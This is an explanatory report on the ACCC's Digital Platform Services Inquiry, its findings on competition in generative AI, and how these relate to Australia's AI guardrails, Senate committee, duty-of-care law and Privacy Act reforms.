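# The ACCC's Digital Platform Services Inquiry and Australia's AI governance agenda

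## What was the Digital Platform Services Inquiry, and what did it find about AI?

The Digital Platform Services Inquiry (the Inquiry) was a study of search engines, social media, app stores, online marketplaces and similar services in Australia. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the independent federal agency that enforces competition and consumer law, ran it from 2020 to 2025 and published ten reports. The last, *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025), has a long chapter on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt).

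The ACCC enforces competition law and consumer law, both found in the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. Competition law covers cartels, misuse of market power, and mergers that would substantially lessen competition. The Australian Consumer Law (ACL), a schedule to the Act, protects buyers from practices such as misleading conduct and unfair contract terms. Both laws apply to firms that sell AI as they do to any other firm.

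Other parts of government handled most other questions about AI, and the ACCC described their work as it stood in March 2025. Treasury, which makes policy on competition and consumer law, had consulted in late 2024 on whether the ACL still suited AI products. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was responsible for AI safety. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory guardrails, binding duties on those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The Attorney-General's Department led the reform of privacy law and convened a group on AI and copyright. The Senate, the upper house of parliament, examined the whole field through a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence.

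Other regulators handle different AI issues. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) issues guidance on using personal information to train AI, and the eSafety Commissioner enforces codes against illegal online material, including AI-generated material. Both share information with the ACCC and the media regulator, ACMA, through the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which the four regulators formalised in March 2022. By 2025 DP-REG had published three working papers on algorithms and generative AI and made submissions to the industry department and the Senate committee.

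### How the Inquiry worked

On 10 February 2020 the government directed the ACCC to examine markets for digital platform services and to report to the Treasurer every six months, finishing by 31 March 2025. The direction covered search, social media, private messaging, content aggregation, media referral and electronic marketplaces, along with digital advertising and the data practices of platforms and data brokers. None of these is an AI service, but the ACCC also had to consider market trends that might change these services, a requirement broad enough to include generative AI.

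| Report | Released | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | October 2020 | Online private messaging |
| 2 | April 2021 | App marketplaces |
| 3 | October 2021 | Search defaults and choice screens |
| 4 | April 2022 | General online retail marketplaces |
| 5 | November 2022 | Regulatory reform |
| 6 | April 2023 | Social media |
| 7 | November 2023 | Expanding ecosystems of the large platforms |
| 8 | May 2024 | Data products and services |
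| 9 | December 2024 | General search, revisited |
| 10 | June 2025 | Final report, including cloud computing and generative AI |

The inquiry was legally a price inquiry, which allowed the ACCC to compel firms to hand over information and documents. The AI chapter shows less use of this power than one might expect. Its footnotes mostly cite company announcements, press reports, foreign regulators' papers, written submissions and commercial data on app use, and the ACCC attributes its chart of which firms operate in each part of the AI industry to publicly available information.

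The ACCC could use the inquiry to describe a market and recommend a law, but it could not make one. In its fifth report, in November 2022, it proposed a digital competition regime of mandatory codes for designated large platforms. The government supported the idea in principle in December 2023 and began consulting on its design in December 2024. The ACCC was still calling for the legislation in its final report.

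### How AI entered

Generative AI came up in the seventh report, which covered the big platforms' expansion into neighbouring markets. In the accompanying media release, *New competition laws needed in response to expansion of digital platforms*, the ACCC described Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as investing heavily in areas such as generative AI and buying smaller companies in those areas. The trade outlet FST Media noted in *ACCC new competition laws needed in response to expansion of digital platforms* that the report identified no specific anti-competitive conduct, though it concluded that the platforms' market power raised the risk of harm.

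On 25 July 2024 the ACCC published an issues paper for the final report and invited submissions on generative AI. Its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said in the accompanying release that the technology might bring "new challenges with major implications for our work". In the same release, the ACCC (2024) left AI in search engines to the ninth report, which was then in preparation. That report described three uses: conversational search, generated summaries and AI-assisted ranking of results.

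The final report is dated March 2025, but the ACCC released it on 23 June 2025, according to its web page introducing the report, *March 2025 final report* (2025). Section 4.2, the AI chapter, is mainly a study of competition. The ACCC did not focus there on consumer protection, apart from surveying consumers, because Treasury was already reviewing AI and the ACL.

### The industry in early 2025

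The ACCC describes the AI industry as a "stack" of three layers: infrastructure (chips and cloud computing) at the bottom, foundation models in the middle, and the applications people use on top. The figures below describe the market between late 2023 and March 2025. The ACCC's later *Recent developments in AI industry snapshot* records better reasoning models, new AI agents and heavy spending on infrastructure since then.

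**Chips.** Ordinary processors cannot feasibly train a large model, so developers need accelerator chips, most often graphics processing units. Estimates put Nvidia's share of AI chips worldwide at between 70% and 95%. Its software helps it keep that share. CUDA, reportedly the programming system that developers use most to build models, works only with Nvidia's chips, so developers who switch to another company's chips must also switch tools. In October 2024 Nvidia said that it had already sold all of the newest chips it could make over the following year, at US$30,000 to US$40,000 each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had designed their own chips, but a single new design can reportedly cost US$500 million.

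**Cloud.** Only a handful of companies can afford to build AI data centres. Other developers rent computing power from a cloud provider or, occasionally, win time on a public supercomputer. The ACCC used data from the research firm Gartner to estimate shares of revenue in 2023 from infrastructure as a service, which is the renting out of computing, storage and networks:

| Provider | Australia | World |
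| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 30.9% | 23% |
| Amazon | 30.1% | 39% |
| Google | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| Others | 18.4% | 29.8% |

Together, the three largest firms took about 82% of the Australian market, against 70% worldwide. Google accounts for the difference, as its Australian share is two and a half times its global share. These figures cover all rented infrastructure, not just the part used for AI, so they show who controls the supply of computing power but are weak evidence of who is leading in AI.

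**Data and expertise.** Training an AI model takes vast amounts of text, images and video. A platform with many users or an index of the web already has much of this, while a newcomer may have to pay for it. OpenAI's licence for News Corp's journalism was reportedly worth more than US$250 million over five years. Skilled staff are also scarce, and large firms have found ways to hire a start-up's staff without buying the start-up. Microsoft, for example, licensed Inflection AI's models and hired most of its 70 employees.

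The cost of training foundation models had climbed steeply. Researchers at Stanford University estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost US$4.3 million in 2020, while in 2023 training GPT-4 cost US$78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra US$191 million. Even so, developers publicly released more than 100 foundation models in 2024, and some gave away their trained models for others to adapt, which spares application developers the cost of training. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had just released a model that reportedly matched the leaders at much lower cost. The ACCC cited OpenAI and DeepSeek as evidence that newer firms can drive innovation, and therefore as a reason to keep the market open to them.

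The ACCC reported that in October 2024, 17 of Australia's 50 most-used apps offered generative AI features to consumers, and another seven were testing or rolling them out. Eight of the ten leading AI apps ran at least partly on OpenAI's models. Australians who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities, spent an average of an hour and 45 minutes a day on it, compared with nine minutes for ChatGPT. It was unclear how companies would recover their spending on AI. One prediction put the AI spending of Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon in 2025 above US$250 billion, and firms had warned investors that large revenues might be years away. The ACCC expected more subscriptions, more advertising and more expensive bundles. Microsoft had already raised the Australian price of Microsoft 365, in part to reflect new AI features.

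### How the harm would arise

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell at every layer of the stack, so each supplies firms it also competes with. The worry is foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control of one layer to keep rivals out of another.

Bundling and tying are the simplest routes. Suppose an insurer keeps its records on one provider's cloud. The provider could refuse to supply the storage unless the insurer also buys its AI model (tying), or it could discount the two together so steeply that using a rival's model, even a better one, would raise the insurer's total bill (bundling). The insurer could move its records, but that takes engineering work, and cloud providers have charged fees for taking data out. If enough customers stay with the provider, the rival loses the sales it needs to recover its training costs, and the provider can later charge more or improve its model less.

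The evidence that customers are stuck in this way came largely from abroad and was mixed. Japan's competition authority surveyed several hundred cloud customers, and 19.3% said they had lacked information when choosing a service. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally found that discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending did not harm competition in their current form. Amazon told the ACCC that barriers to switching were "not detectable empirically" and that customers choose a provider afresh for each task. The ACCC replied that it would need further analysis to know whether Australian customers do this. It added, reasonably, that choosing afresh for new tasks does not help a customer who wants to move an existing one.

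Cloud providers could engage in self-preferencing through the catalogues in which they offer business customers both their own AI models and those of competitors, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A provider could give its own model the prominent place or better terms, or make rival models work less smoothly with its other services. Similarly, a platform could build its own assistant into a social network or an app store and keep others out. However, the ACCC counted the presence of competing models in the catalogues among the ways in which cloud services help competition in AI.

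Partnerships between cloud firms and AI developers were the most concrete concern, since the deals already existed. Microsoft had reportedly invested up to US$13 billion in OpenAI. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and after that kept a right of first refusal over new capacity. Amazon had put US$8 billion into Anthropic, which had to use Amazon as its primary cloud provider and Amazon's chips for future models. Terms like these can do harm by depriving competing clouds of one of the few customers large enough to help them grow, and by making the developer dependent on a backer it might have competed with.

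The ACCC relied on foreign investigations to assess partnerships between cloud firms and AI developers. The US Federal Trade Commission studied three such partnerships and reported in January 2025 that the cloud firms held significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with varying consultation, control and exclusivity rights. It also found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking a small group of firms. It had also investigated whether five of them amounted to mergers, but closed all five inquiries. Microsoft's submission to the ACCC argued that partnerships instead let in firms that could not proceed alone. Partnerships could plausibly restrict competition or help it, and which effect dominates probably depends on how exclusive the terms are.

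The ACCC also passed on a warning from overseas that pricing algorithms could help firms in other markets to collude.

The ACCC used Australian evidence to describe the market, namely cloud market shares, app data and a consumer survey. Its accounts of how harm would follow came from other jurisdictions and from submissions. The ACCC acknowledged this, writing that it would need to analyse generative AI in Australia further before reaching any conclusions about how strong competition was or what threatened it. Its media release on the final report was a little firmer. In it, Cass-Gottlieb said "we found" that the three big cloud providers operate at several layers of the market, and then that such firms "may be incentivised" to harm competitors, though only the first statement is a finding about Australia.

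### What consumers said

Lonergan Research surveyed 3,075 people aged 14 and over online for the ACCC in October and November 2024. When asked what concerns, if any, they had about generative AI, 96% gave at least one. The most common were misuse by scammers and the privacy of personal information (65% each), followed by harmful or fake content (59%), people relying on AI instead of human judgement (53%) and inaccurate answers (52%). Bias was the least common specific concern, at 41%.

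The 96% figure counts anyone with at least one concern, however mild, so it measures how widespread unease is, not how strong it is. In the same survey, 35% said they did not really know what "generative artificial intelligence" means and 9% had never heard of it, so many of those with concerns must have had only a vague idea of what it is. On the more informative questions about specific practices, 83% thought companies should seek consent before using consumers' data to train AI, and 89% thought Meta should let Australians opt out of having their public Facebook and Instagram posts used in this way, as it let Europeans do.

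Many people used the technology despite their worries. Of those who knew of any generative AI tool, 59% had used one in the past six months, ranging from 82% of people aged 14 to 29 to 31% of those aged 65 and over. Only 6% of ChatGPT's users had a paid subscription.

### The six recommendations

Four of the final report's recommendations repeat those of the fifth report, which was published 19 days before ChatGPT was released. Only the final report's fifth recommendation mentions generative AI, and in it the ACCC asks for the means to continue its monitoring. The ACCC wanted the first investigations under the new regime to cover app stores, mobile operating systems and advertising technology, with cloud and AI left for later.

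1. The government should ban unfair trading practices across the whole economy and strengthen the law on unfair contract terms.
2. Platforms should have to prevent and remove scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, meet minimum standards for handling complaints, and answer to an independent ombuds scheme.
3. A new power should allow mandatory codes of conduct for designated platforms, with each code covering one type of service.
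4. Those codes should be able to target particular practices, including anti-competitive tying and self-preferencing, obstacles to switching, and unfair dealings with business users.
5. The ACCC should go on monitoring emerging technologies such as generative AI under the new regime, with adequate funding and compulsory information-gathering powers.
6. The government should coordinate its regulation of platforms across portfolios and make DP-REG permanent, with resources for at least five years.

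## How did the Inquiry connect with the AI safety consultations, the proposed guardrails and the Senate committee?

The ACCC took part in AI safety policy mainly through DP-REG, the forum it shares with the media, online safety and privacy regulators. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the forum made two submissions to the industry department and one to the Senate committee. The ACCC referred to the Inquiry's reports in two of the three. It described the guardrails proposal and the Senate inquiry in the Inquiry's final report, but none of the report's six recommendations concerns either.

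### The 2023 consultation

In June 2023 the industry department published a discussion paper on whether Australia needed new rules for AI. It suggested first assessing how well existing laws protected people. DP-REG agreed in its joint submission that July. Where existing laws fell short, the regulators wanted the government to strengthen them before it considered a separate regime for AI.

In its part of the submission, the ACCC drew heavily on the Inquiry's fifth report, which it had published the previous year. It repeated the report's remedies, including checks on certain business users, codes of conduct and a ban on unfair trading practices, and linked them to AI. AI could make scams and fake reviews more numerous and more convincing, and large platforms could use it to favour their own products in ways that are harder to detect.

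The ACCC designed all of these remedies before ChatGPT came out, but they still largely suit familiar harms that AI merely increases. A fake review, for example, misleads shoppers whether a person or an AI wrote it. The remedies are less suited to pricing algorithms. The regulators warned that two competing algorithms might each learn that higher prices are more profitable, and that this would probably be legal under current rules, but they did not propose a remedy.

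The ACCC also wanted the ACL to state more clearly how it applies to AI products and to place an explicit duty on businesses to supply safe goods and services. It gave the example of a smart home system that a software update makes unsafe, where it is hard to say who is liable. The government later funded a review of AI and consumer law from the A$4.2 million set aside in the 2024–25 Budget for clarifying existing laws. The industry department did not mention the ACCC when it described that funding, so the review may be unrelated to the ACCC's requests.

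In the same submission, the eSafety Commissioner asked the government to consider ex ante rules, which would apply during development. It did so because its programme for building safety into products is voluntary, and its powers generally apply only once a product has reached Australians. This request is slightly at odds with the forum's shared advice to try existing laws first.

The government's interim response of January 2024 was closer to eSafety's view. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later summarised the response in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), reporting a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm, a view it attributed to submissions in general. The ACCC put the Inquiry's proposals to the department in its 2023 submission, but there is no sign that they changed what the government decided.

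### The guardrails proposal

The department proposed mandatory guardrails in the same September 2024 paper. It started from the finding, which it drew from consultation, that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

The new duties would not have applied to most uses of AI. The department considered planning parcel deliveries and monitoring the weather, for example, to be low-risk. For a system with a known or foreseeable use, it proposed principles for judging whether that use was high-risk. This method works badly for a model like GPT-4, which people can use for almost anything, so the department proposed a separate category of general-purpose AI, covering any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes.

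Ten proposed guardrails for high-risk AI would bind developers, who build, train or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. Both would have to test systems before and after release, and be open with the public, authorities and other firms in the supply chain about how they made and used the systems. They would also be accountable for managing the risks. The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best prevent the harm.

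The guardrails and the ACCC's proposed digital competition regime are both ex ante rules, but the guardrails would apply to high-risk uses of AI and the competition regime to companies the government designates. Suppose a small software firm rents a language model from a large cloud provider and uses it to build a tool that screens job applications. If the law classed hiring as high-risk, the firm would have to test the tool and be open about its use, however small the firm was. The competition regime would bind the cloud provider, if it were designated, and would deal with questions such as whether it had forced the firm to take the provider's own model. Compliance with one set of rules would be little evidence of compliance with the other, because the tool could treat every applicant fairly even if the firm had no real choice of model.

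The department's account of harm reflected this difference. It listed harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society. Its examples of harm to organisations were software vulnerabilities and cyber-attacks. They did not include a dominant firm shutting out its rivals, the ACCC's main concern.

There were three options for putting the guardrails into law:

1. Amend existing laws one by one, so that each regulator applies the guardrails in its own field.
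2. Pass a framework law with common definitions and duties, and amend existing laws to match.
3. Pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

DP-REG chose the second option in an October 2024 letter signed by the ACCC's chair and representatives of the other three regulators. The letter does not discuss the content of the guardrails, which DP-REG left to its members' own submissions, so it shows little about the ACCC's views beyond legal design.

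The regulators gave three reasons for opposing an AI Act. They thought a law about one technology would become outdated as the technology changed. A new AI regulator might duplicate the work of existing ones, for instance by requiring transparency reports that platforms already had to provide. And consumers might not know whether to complain to it, because they often cannot tell whether a company used AI to make a decision.

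The last argument is the most persuasive. A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection but may never learn that software made the decision, and a regulator that handles all complaints about hiring can help either way. The argument about duplication is weaker because it assumes that an AI Act would come with its own regulator, when Parliament could leave enforcement to existing bodies. The worry about pace also applies less to rules built around uses, as most of the department's were, than to rules built around particular techniques. The regulators also had a stake in the answer, since the second option would have left enforcement to them.

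They did not think a framework law would be enough by itself. They also wanted fewer barriers to sharing information, better technical skills and a way of passing complaints to the right agency. They mentioned Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has its own chief executive and staff, as a model.

### The Senate committee

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, while the department was still working on the guardrails. DP-REG sent written evidence in May. The ACCC used it to list its concerns about AI: scams and misleading advertising, chatbots that state falsehoods with authority, weak competition in the supply of AI, and algorithms that help competitors coordinate prices. The ACCC also told the committee that the Inquiry's ninth report would examine how generative AI was affecting competition in search.

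The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, gave evidence in the same month. Its submission, *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), argued that AI could greatly improve productivity and that regulation should enable rather than stifle its adoption. The submission predates the guardrails paper, so it addresses regulation in general and does not assess the three options.

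The committee wanted to go further than either body. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024) first recommended a single AI Act, which DP-REG had advised the department against a month earlier. Its second recommendation was to define high-risk AI by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples, and its third was to include general-purpose models in that list. AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright 'pirates'* explained that AI tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI would count as high-risk under the committee's plan.

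None of the committee's 13 recommendations is about market power. The nearest is to give more support to Australia's own AI capability. This is industry policy, which might reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but would not restrain them. Two others are to make developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted work they train on, and to consider how to pay creators when AI products draw on it. The rest deal mostly with workers, automated decisions and the growth of AI infrastructure.

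The most likely explanation is that the committee was not asked to consider competition. The terms of reference in its full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), have seven headings, which include bias, threats to democracy and environmental effects, but not competition. The report's four-page list of abbreviations has no entry for the ACCC or DP-REG, which is weak evidence that neither figured much in the committee's reasoning.

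The committee was also divided. In their *Dissenting report*, its Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, accepted that AI policy should protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions, but did not want these safeguards to hinder AI's opportunities. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock added further proposals. The government's response grouped these proposals under headings such as data centres, workers, elections and copyright.

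The government did not answer until 1 April 2026. Its response did not explicitly accept or reject the proposed AI Act (Australian Government, 2026). It replied to the first three recommendations that established laws, including competition and consumer law, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI. The industry department had consulted 21 agencies on the response. The list included Treasury and the eSafety Commissioner but not the ACCC, even though the government was relying partly on laws that the ACCC enforces. Treasury, which is responsible for competition policy, may have represented that area.

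### What happened to the guardrails

By then the government had changed course. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 aims to capture the opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For the third aim, the government chose to adapt existing laws as problems arose, and it set up an AI Safety Institute to help. The institute tests advanced models and advises ministers and regulators, but is not a regulator itself. It has A$29.8 million over four years.

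Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, is the plan's sharpest critic among those discussed here. In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, Fraser (2026) wrote that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. Ed Husic had driven the proposal as industry minister, and by Fraser's account it was dropped when Tim Ayres took over in May 2025. The government also spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening an expert body to advise it on AI, then scrapped it in February 2026.

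Fraser's main complaint is that the government contradicted itself, and the documents support this. In September 2024 the industry department wrote that the existing system was not fit for purpose. Fifteen months later the government made that system the basis of its policy. New evidence could have justified the change, but the government offered none in its reply to the Senate committee.

The outcome matched the regulators' 2023 recommendation to use existing laws first, but not their later position. By October 2024 they supported a framework law for the guardrails, which the government did not pass. The government also did not cite their advice when it explained its approach to the Senate committee.

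In July 2026 a group of ministers tried to give the policy more shape. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* are five pieces of work:

| Priority | Lead minister |
| --- | --- |
| A digital duty of care for technology companies | Communications |
| A second round of privacy reform | Attorney-General |
| AI safety at work | Employment and Workplace Relations |
| Consumer law on risks such as surveillance pricing and AI shopping agents | Assistant Minister for Competition |
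| Rules for automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General |

Fraser objected that most of these were old projects that the government had neglected. The government had promised the duty of care and consultation on privacy reform in 2024, and a royal commission had recommended rules for automated decisions in 2023. Fraser also asked who would coordinate the projects. The prime minister was setting up an Office of AI in his department, but its powers and its relationship to the AI Safety Institute were unclear. The table supports this concern, since it divides five priorities among four ministers, with no one listed as in charge of all five.

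The list omits competition, the Inquiry's main subject. One priority concerns consumer law, which the ACCC enforces, but none concerns competition between AI firms or the digital competition regime. The ministers said the list was not exhaustive, so the omission shows what they considered urgent but does not rule out action on competition.

### The digital duty of care

Parliament acted quickly on the first priority. The Digital Duty of Care Bill was introduced in October 2026 (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), and Parliament passed it on 25 November. The vote was 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

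The Act requires online services to reduce the risk of foreseeable harm before it happens. It sets minimum safety standards for services including games, apps and AI chatbots. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, but it needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and agreed to raise the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with A$300 billion in revenue, the maximum would be A$15 billion. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador also objected, saying that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

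Fraser had called the duty of care a possible bright spot in July, because a general duty can cover many kinds of AI harm without a separate rule for each. The duty does some of what the guardrails would have done, since it imposes obligations before harm occurs and covers chatbots. But it applies to online services, while the guardrails would have covered high-risk AI throughout the economy, including tools that employers use out of public view.

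The new law also resembles the Inquiry's second recommendation, on scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, because both make platforms responsible for preventing harm. The government described the duty of care as online safety policy, and its closest forerunner in the AI consultations is the eSafety Commissioner's 2023 argument for earlier intervention. The ACCC's proposals were developed in parallel, and the sources do not record a direct link.

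### Making DP-REG permanent

The clearest case of influence between the Inquiry and the other AI work is the ACCC's use of DP-REG's working papers on AI and algorithms. The ACCC drew on them in the Inquiry to examine how generative AI might affect competition in related markets. DP-REG cited this example when the ACCC released its final report in June 2025, in a joint statement supporting the recommendation to make the forum permanent. The members argued that a permanent forum could track problems that cross the agencies' regulatory boundaries, and that joint research would save four agencies from studying the same technology separately.

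Permanence matters because DP-REG is only an arrangement among its members, without formal government endorsement or dedicated funding. Each member keeps its own powers and priorities, so the trade journalists McIntyre, Cameron and Birmingham (2025) overstated what the forum can do when they called it a "super regulator" in *Last stand*.

A year later, between 28 May and 2 June, the four regulators signed DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) reported on 17 June. Under the memorandum, one regulator may give another information if it reasonably believes that doing so would help the other's work on platforms or DP-REG's aims, no law prevents it, and the other has agreed to receive it. For example, if the ACCC learned during a competition inquiry that a platform was training AI on private messages, it could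 tell the privacy regulator only if the secrecy rules on the ACCC's material allowed it.

The regulators can also second staff to one another and run joint training. None of this is binding. A member may refuse a request for almost any reason and may leave on 14 days' notice. The memorandum commits no money and lasts as long as DP-REG operates, so it gives the forum clearer procedures but does not secure its future. Only the heads of the four regulators signed it, and the funding the ACCC asked for would have to come from the government.

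The memorandum does not mention AI. Its definition of a digital platform lists the same six services, from search engines to electronic marketplaces, that the government had told the ACCC to study in 2020. The list is open-ended, so the regulators can still cooperate on chatbots. Understanding AI remains one of DP-REG's strategic priorities, but its 2026 work program has no project specifically on AI. Its most detailed plan is to look for gaps in how consumers and small businesses can resolve disputes with platforms, a problem the ACCC first raised in 2019.

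## How did the ACCC's platform work shape privacy law, and where does that leave AI?

The ACCC's platform work has a more direct link to privacy law than to AI safety policy. That link began with an earlier study, the Digital Platforms Inquiry, which the ACCC ran from 2017 to 2019. Its final report included four recommendations on privacy. The government responded in December 2019 and began reviewing the Privacy Act, the national law on handling personal information, in October 2020. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*, a law firm's guide to the changes, also begins its history of the reforms with the ACCC's study.

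The Attorney-General released the review's report in February 2023, and the government responded that September. Parliament then passed a first round of changes in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which received Royal Assent on 10 December 2024. A second round is still in draft.

### What became of the 2019 recommendations

In Appendix B of the Inquiry's final report, the ACCC recorded the status of each recommendation in March 2025. The last column below adds what the August 2026 draft would do. "Noted" means the government acknowledged a recommendation without committing to it.

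| 2019 recommendation | Response in 2019 | Status in March 2025 | 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update the definition of personal information | Supported in principle | Not done | Broader definition |
| Strengthen notices to consumers | Supported in principle | Partly done, through disclosure of automated decisions | Clearer notices |
| Strengthen consent and default settings | Supported in principle | Not done | Stricter consent, including for trading data |
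| Let people have their information erased | Noted | Not done | A right against large platforms only |
| Let individuals take direct legal action | Supported in principle | Partly done, through the privacy tort | No further right to sue |
| Raise penalties | Supported | Done in December 2022 | |
| Reform privacy law more broadly | Supported | Partly done | A "fair and reasonable" test |
| Create a privacy code for digital platforms | Supported in principle | Not done, but a children's code is required | No platform code |
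| Create a tort for serious invasions of privacy | Noted | Done in 2024 | |

The government's first response was a poor guide to what followed. It only noted the proposed tort, which became law within five years, but supported in principle a new definition of personal information, which is still a draft. The ACCC had called for broader reform because of the growth in data collection, and it pointed out that the 2024 Act did not address that growth. This is a large gap for AI training.

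The ACCC helped start the reform but did not design all of it. The government received about 900 written submissions in total, and the Privacy Act review developed its own proposals, including the duty to disclose automated decisions, which is the part of the 2024 Act most closely related to AI. None of the ACCC's privacy recommendations, as listed in Appendix B, mentions automated decisions.

### What the 2024 Act does about AI

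The disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* (2026). Organisations must say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or materially inform, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The policy must also describe the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved, according to Neely's *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (2026). The duty covers ordinary software as well as AI, even if a person makes the final decision.

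An employer that uses software to rank job applications would probably have to say so in its privacy policy, even if a manager chooses from the ranking. A rejected applicant who read the policy would learn only how the employer handles applications in general, and the policy would not have to explain why the software ranked that applicant low.

The privacy regulator, the OAIC, announced guidance in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), ten weeks before the start date. It can now penalise a deficient policy without going to court. Neely puts the maximum penalty at A$66,000 and notes that the OAIC does not need a complaint or evidence of harm. This year the OAIC checked the policies of about 60 businesses, including pharmacies and car rental firms, and found that a significant proportion did not comply. On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced its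 first infringement and compliance notices under the new powers.

The tort lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy. *Privacy Reform* (2026), from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that it is the only part of the Privacy Act that applies to individuals acting in a personal capacity. If someone secretly filmed strangers with smart glasses and used AI to identify them, the Act's other rules would not apply, but the strangers might be able to sue, provided the invasion was serious enough and the public interest did not justify it. The department acknowledged that people may not know how the tort applies to such devices.

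The 2024 Act also requires the OAIC to write a Children's Online Privacy Code for online services that children are likely to use, which could include AI chatbots as well as social media. The code is the closest the Act comes to the platform code the ACCC wanted, though it protects only children.

### What the second round would change

The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, released the draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill on 31 August 2026, a month after the government listed privacy reform among its AI priorities. It is part of a package of about 40 proposals. In *A new era for privacy*, Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Allens, call it the most significant overhaul since the current privacy principles began in 2014.

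The draft would extend the definition of personal information from information "about" a person to information that "relates to" a person. A company could hold personal information without knowing someone's name, provided that it could single that person out. Generating information would also count as "collecting" it, so the Act would clearly cover what an AI system infers about a person. The department gives the example of a customer who orders a halal meal. The order alone is not sensitive information. But if the company later uses the order to work out the customer's religion for marketing, it has collected sensitive information and generally needs consent.

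Consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous, which would probably rule out pre-ticked boxes. Companies would also need consent for direct marketing and for trading personal information, which means disclosing it for money or another benefit.

The main change is a rule that companies may collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so is fair and reasonable. They would have to consider seven factors:

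- what a reasonable person would expect
- how the activity relates to the company's functions
- how open the company is about it
- whether less information would be enough
- whether people have a genuine choice
- whether the risks are proportionate to the benefits
- for children, their best interests

No factor is decisive.

The draft is looser than current law in two ways that could help AI developers. It would drop the express requirement for consent to unexpected new uses of information a company already holds. It would also let companies collect sensitive information without consent from publicly available documents, which can include social media posts. Both activities would still have to be fair and reasonable, so the OAIC and the courts would largely decide whether a company could train a model on public posts. The draft would not generally guarantee the consent to AI training that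 most people in the ACCC's survey wanted.

The right to erasure would apply to platforms that average at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia or whose corporate group has revenue of at least A$500 million. A platform could refuse if erasure was technically infeasible despite reasonable steps. This exception may prove important for AI, because a platform that can delete someone's posts might still argue that it cannot remove their influence from a model it has already trained.

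Submissions closed on 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department says the Bill is subject to further government consideration, and there was no report of its introduction to Parliament by early December 2026.

### The case against further reform

The most obvious objection is cost. Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* (2026) warns that organisations would have to substantially overhaul how they operate, after a first round that required little of them. Advertising companies would also need consent before passing on personal information for direct marketing, including through the tracking pixels that record visits to web pages, according to PPC Land's *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (2026).

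The draft makes some allowance for both. A service that earns money from targeted advertising could offer different terms to people who refuse it, as long as they have a genuine choice. Sending data to a contractor that acts only on the company's instructions would not count as trading. The right to erasure would not apply to most businesses. In *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), published by the Attorney-General's portfolio, Rowland also argued that building trust is "good for people and good for business". That is plausible, but she did not estimate the gain to compare with the cost.

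Businesses could also object that they cannot predict how a regulator will weigh seven factors. The department says that one test would replace several complex obligations and adapt to new technology, and that the OAIC would publish guidance with examples. This makes a stronger case that the law would be simpler than that its application would be predictable. Today, a company that wants to reuse customer records to train a chatbot can ask whether it has consent. Under the draft, it would often have to make a judgement instead, and might learn only later that the OAIC disagreed.

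Companies also had only 18 days to respond to 54 pages of legislation, and the department encouraged submissions of around 1,000 words. The government has consulted on privacy reform for years, but much of the drafting was new.

### How the OAIC saw the guardrails

In its submission on the proposed mandatory guardrails, the OAIC called itself "in many ways the default regulator of AI", because AI depends on data and much of that data is personal. It supported the guardrails but saw a large overlap with privacy law. For example, the data governance guardrail resembled existing duties to keep personal information accurate and secure, and the guardrail on telling people when they are dealing with AI resembled existing duties to notify them about data collection.

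Like the other members of DP-REG, the OAIC therefore preferred a framework law. It suggested strengthening existing laws first, then perhaps writing many of the guardrails into codes under the Privacy Act. It thought the government could consider a dedicated AI regulator later, once the gaps in existing law were clearer, so it was less opposed to one than DP-REG's joint letter might suggest.

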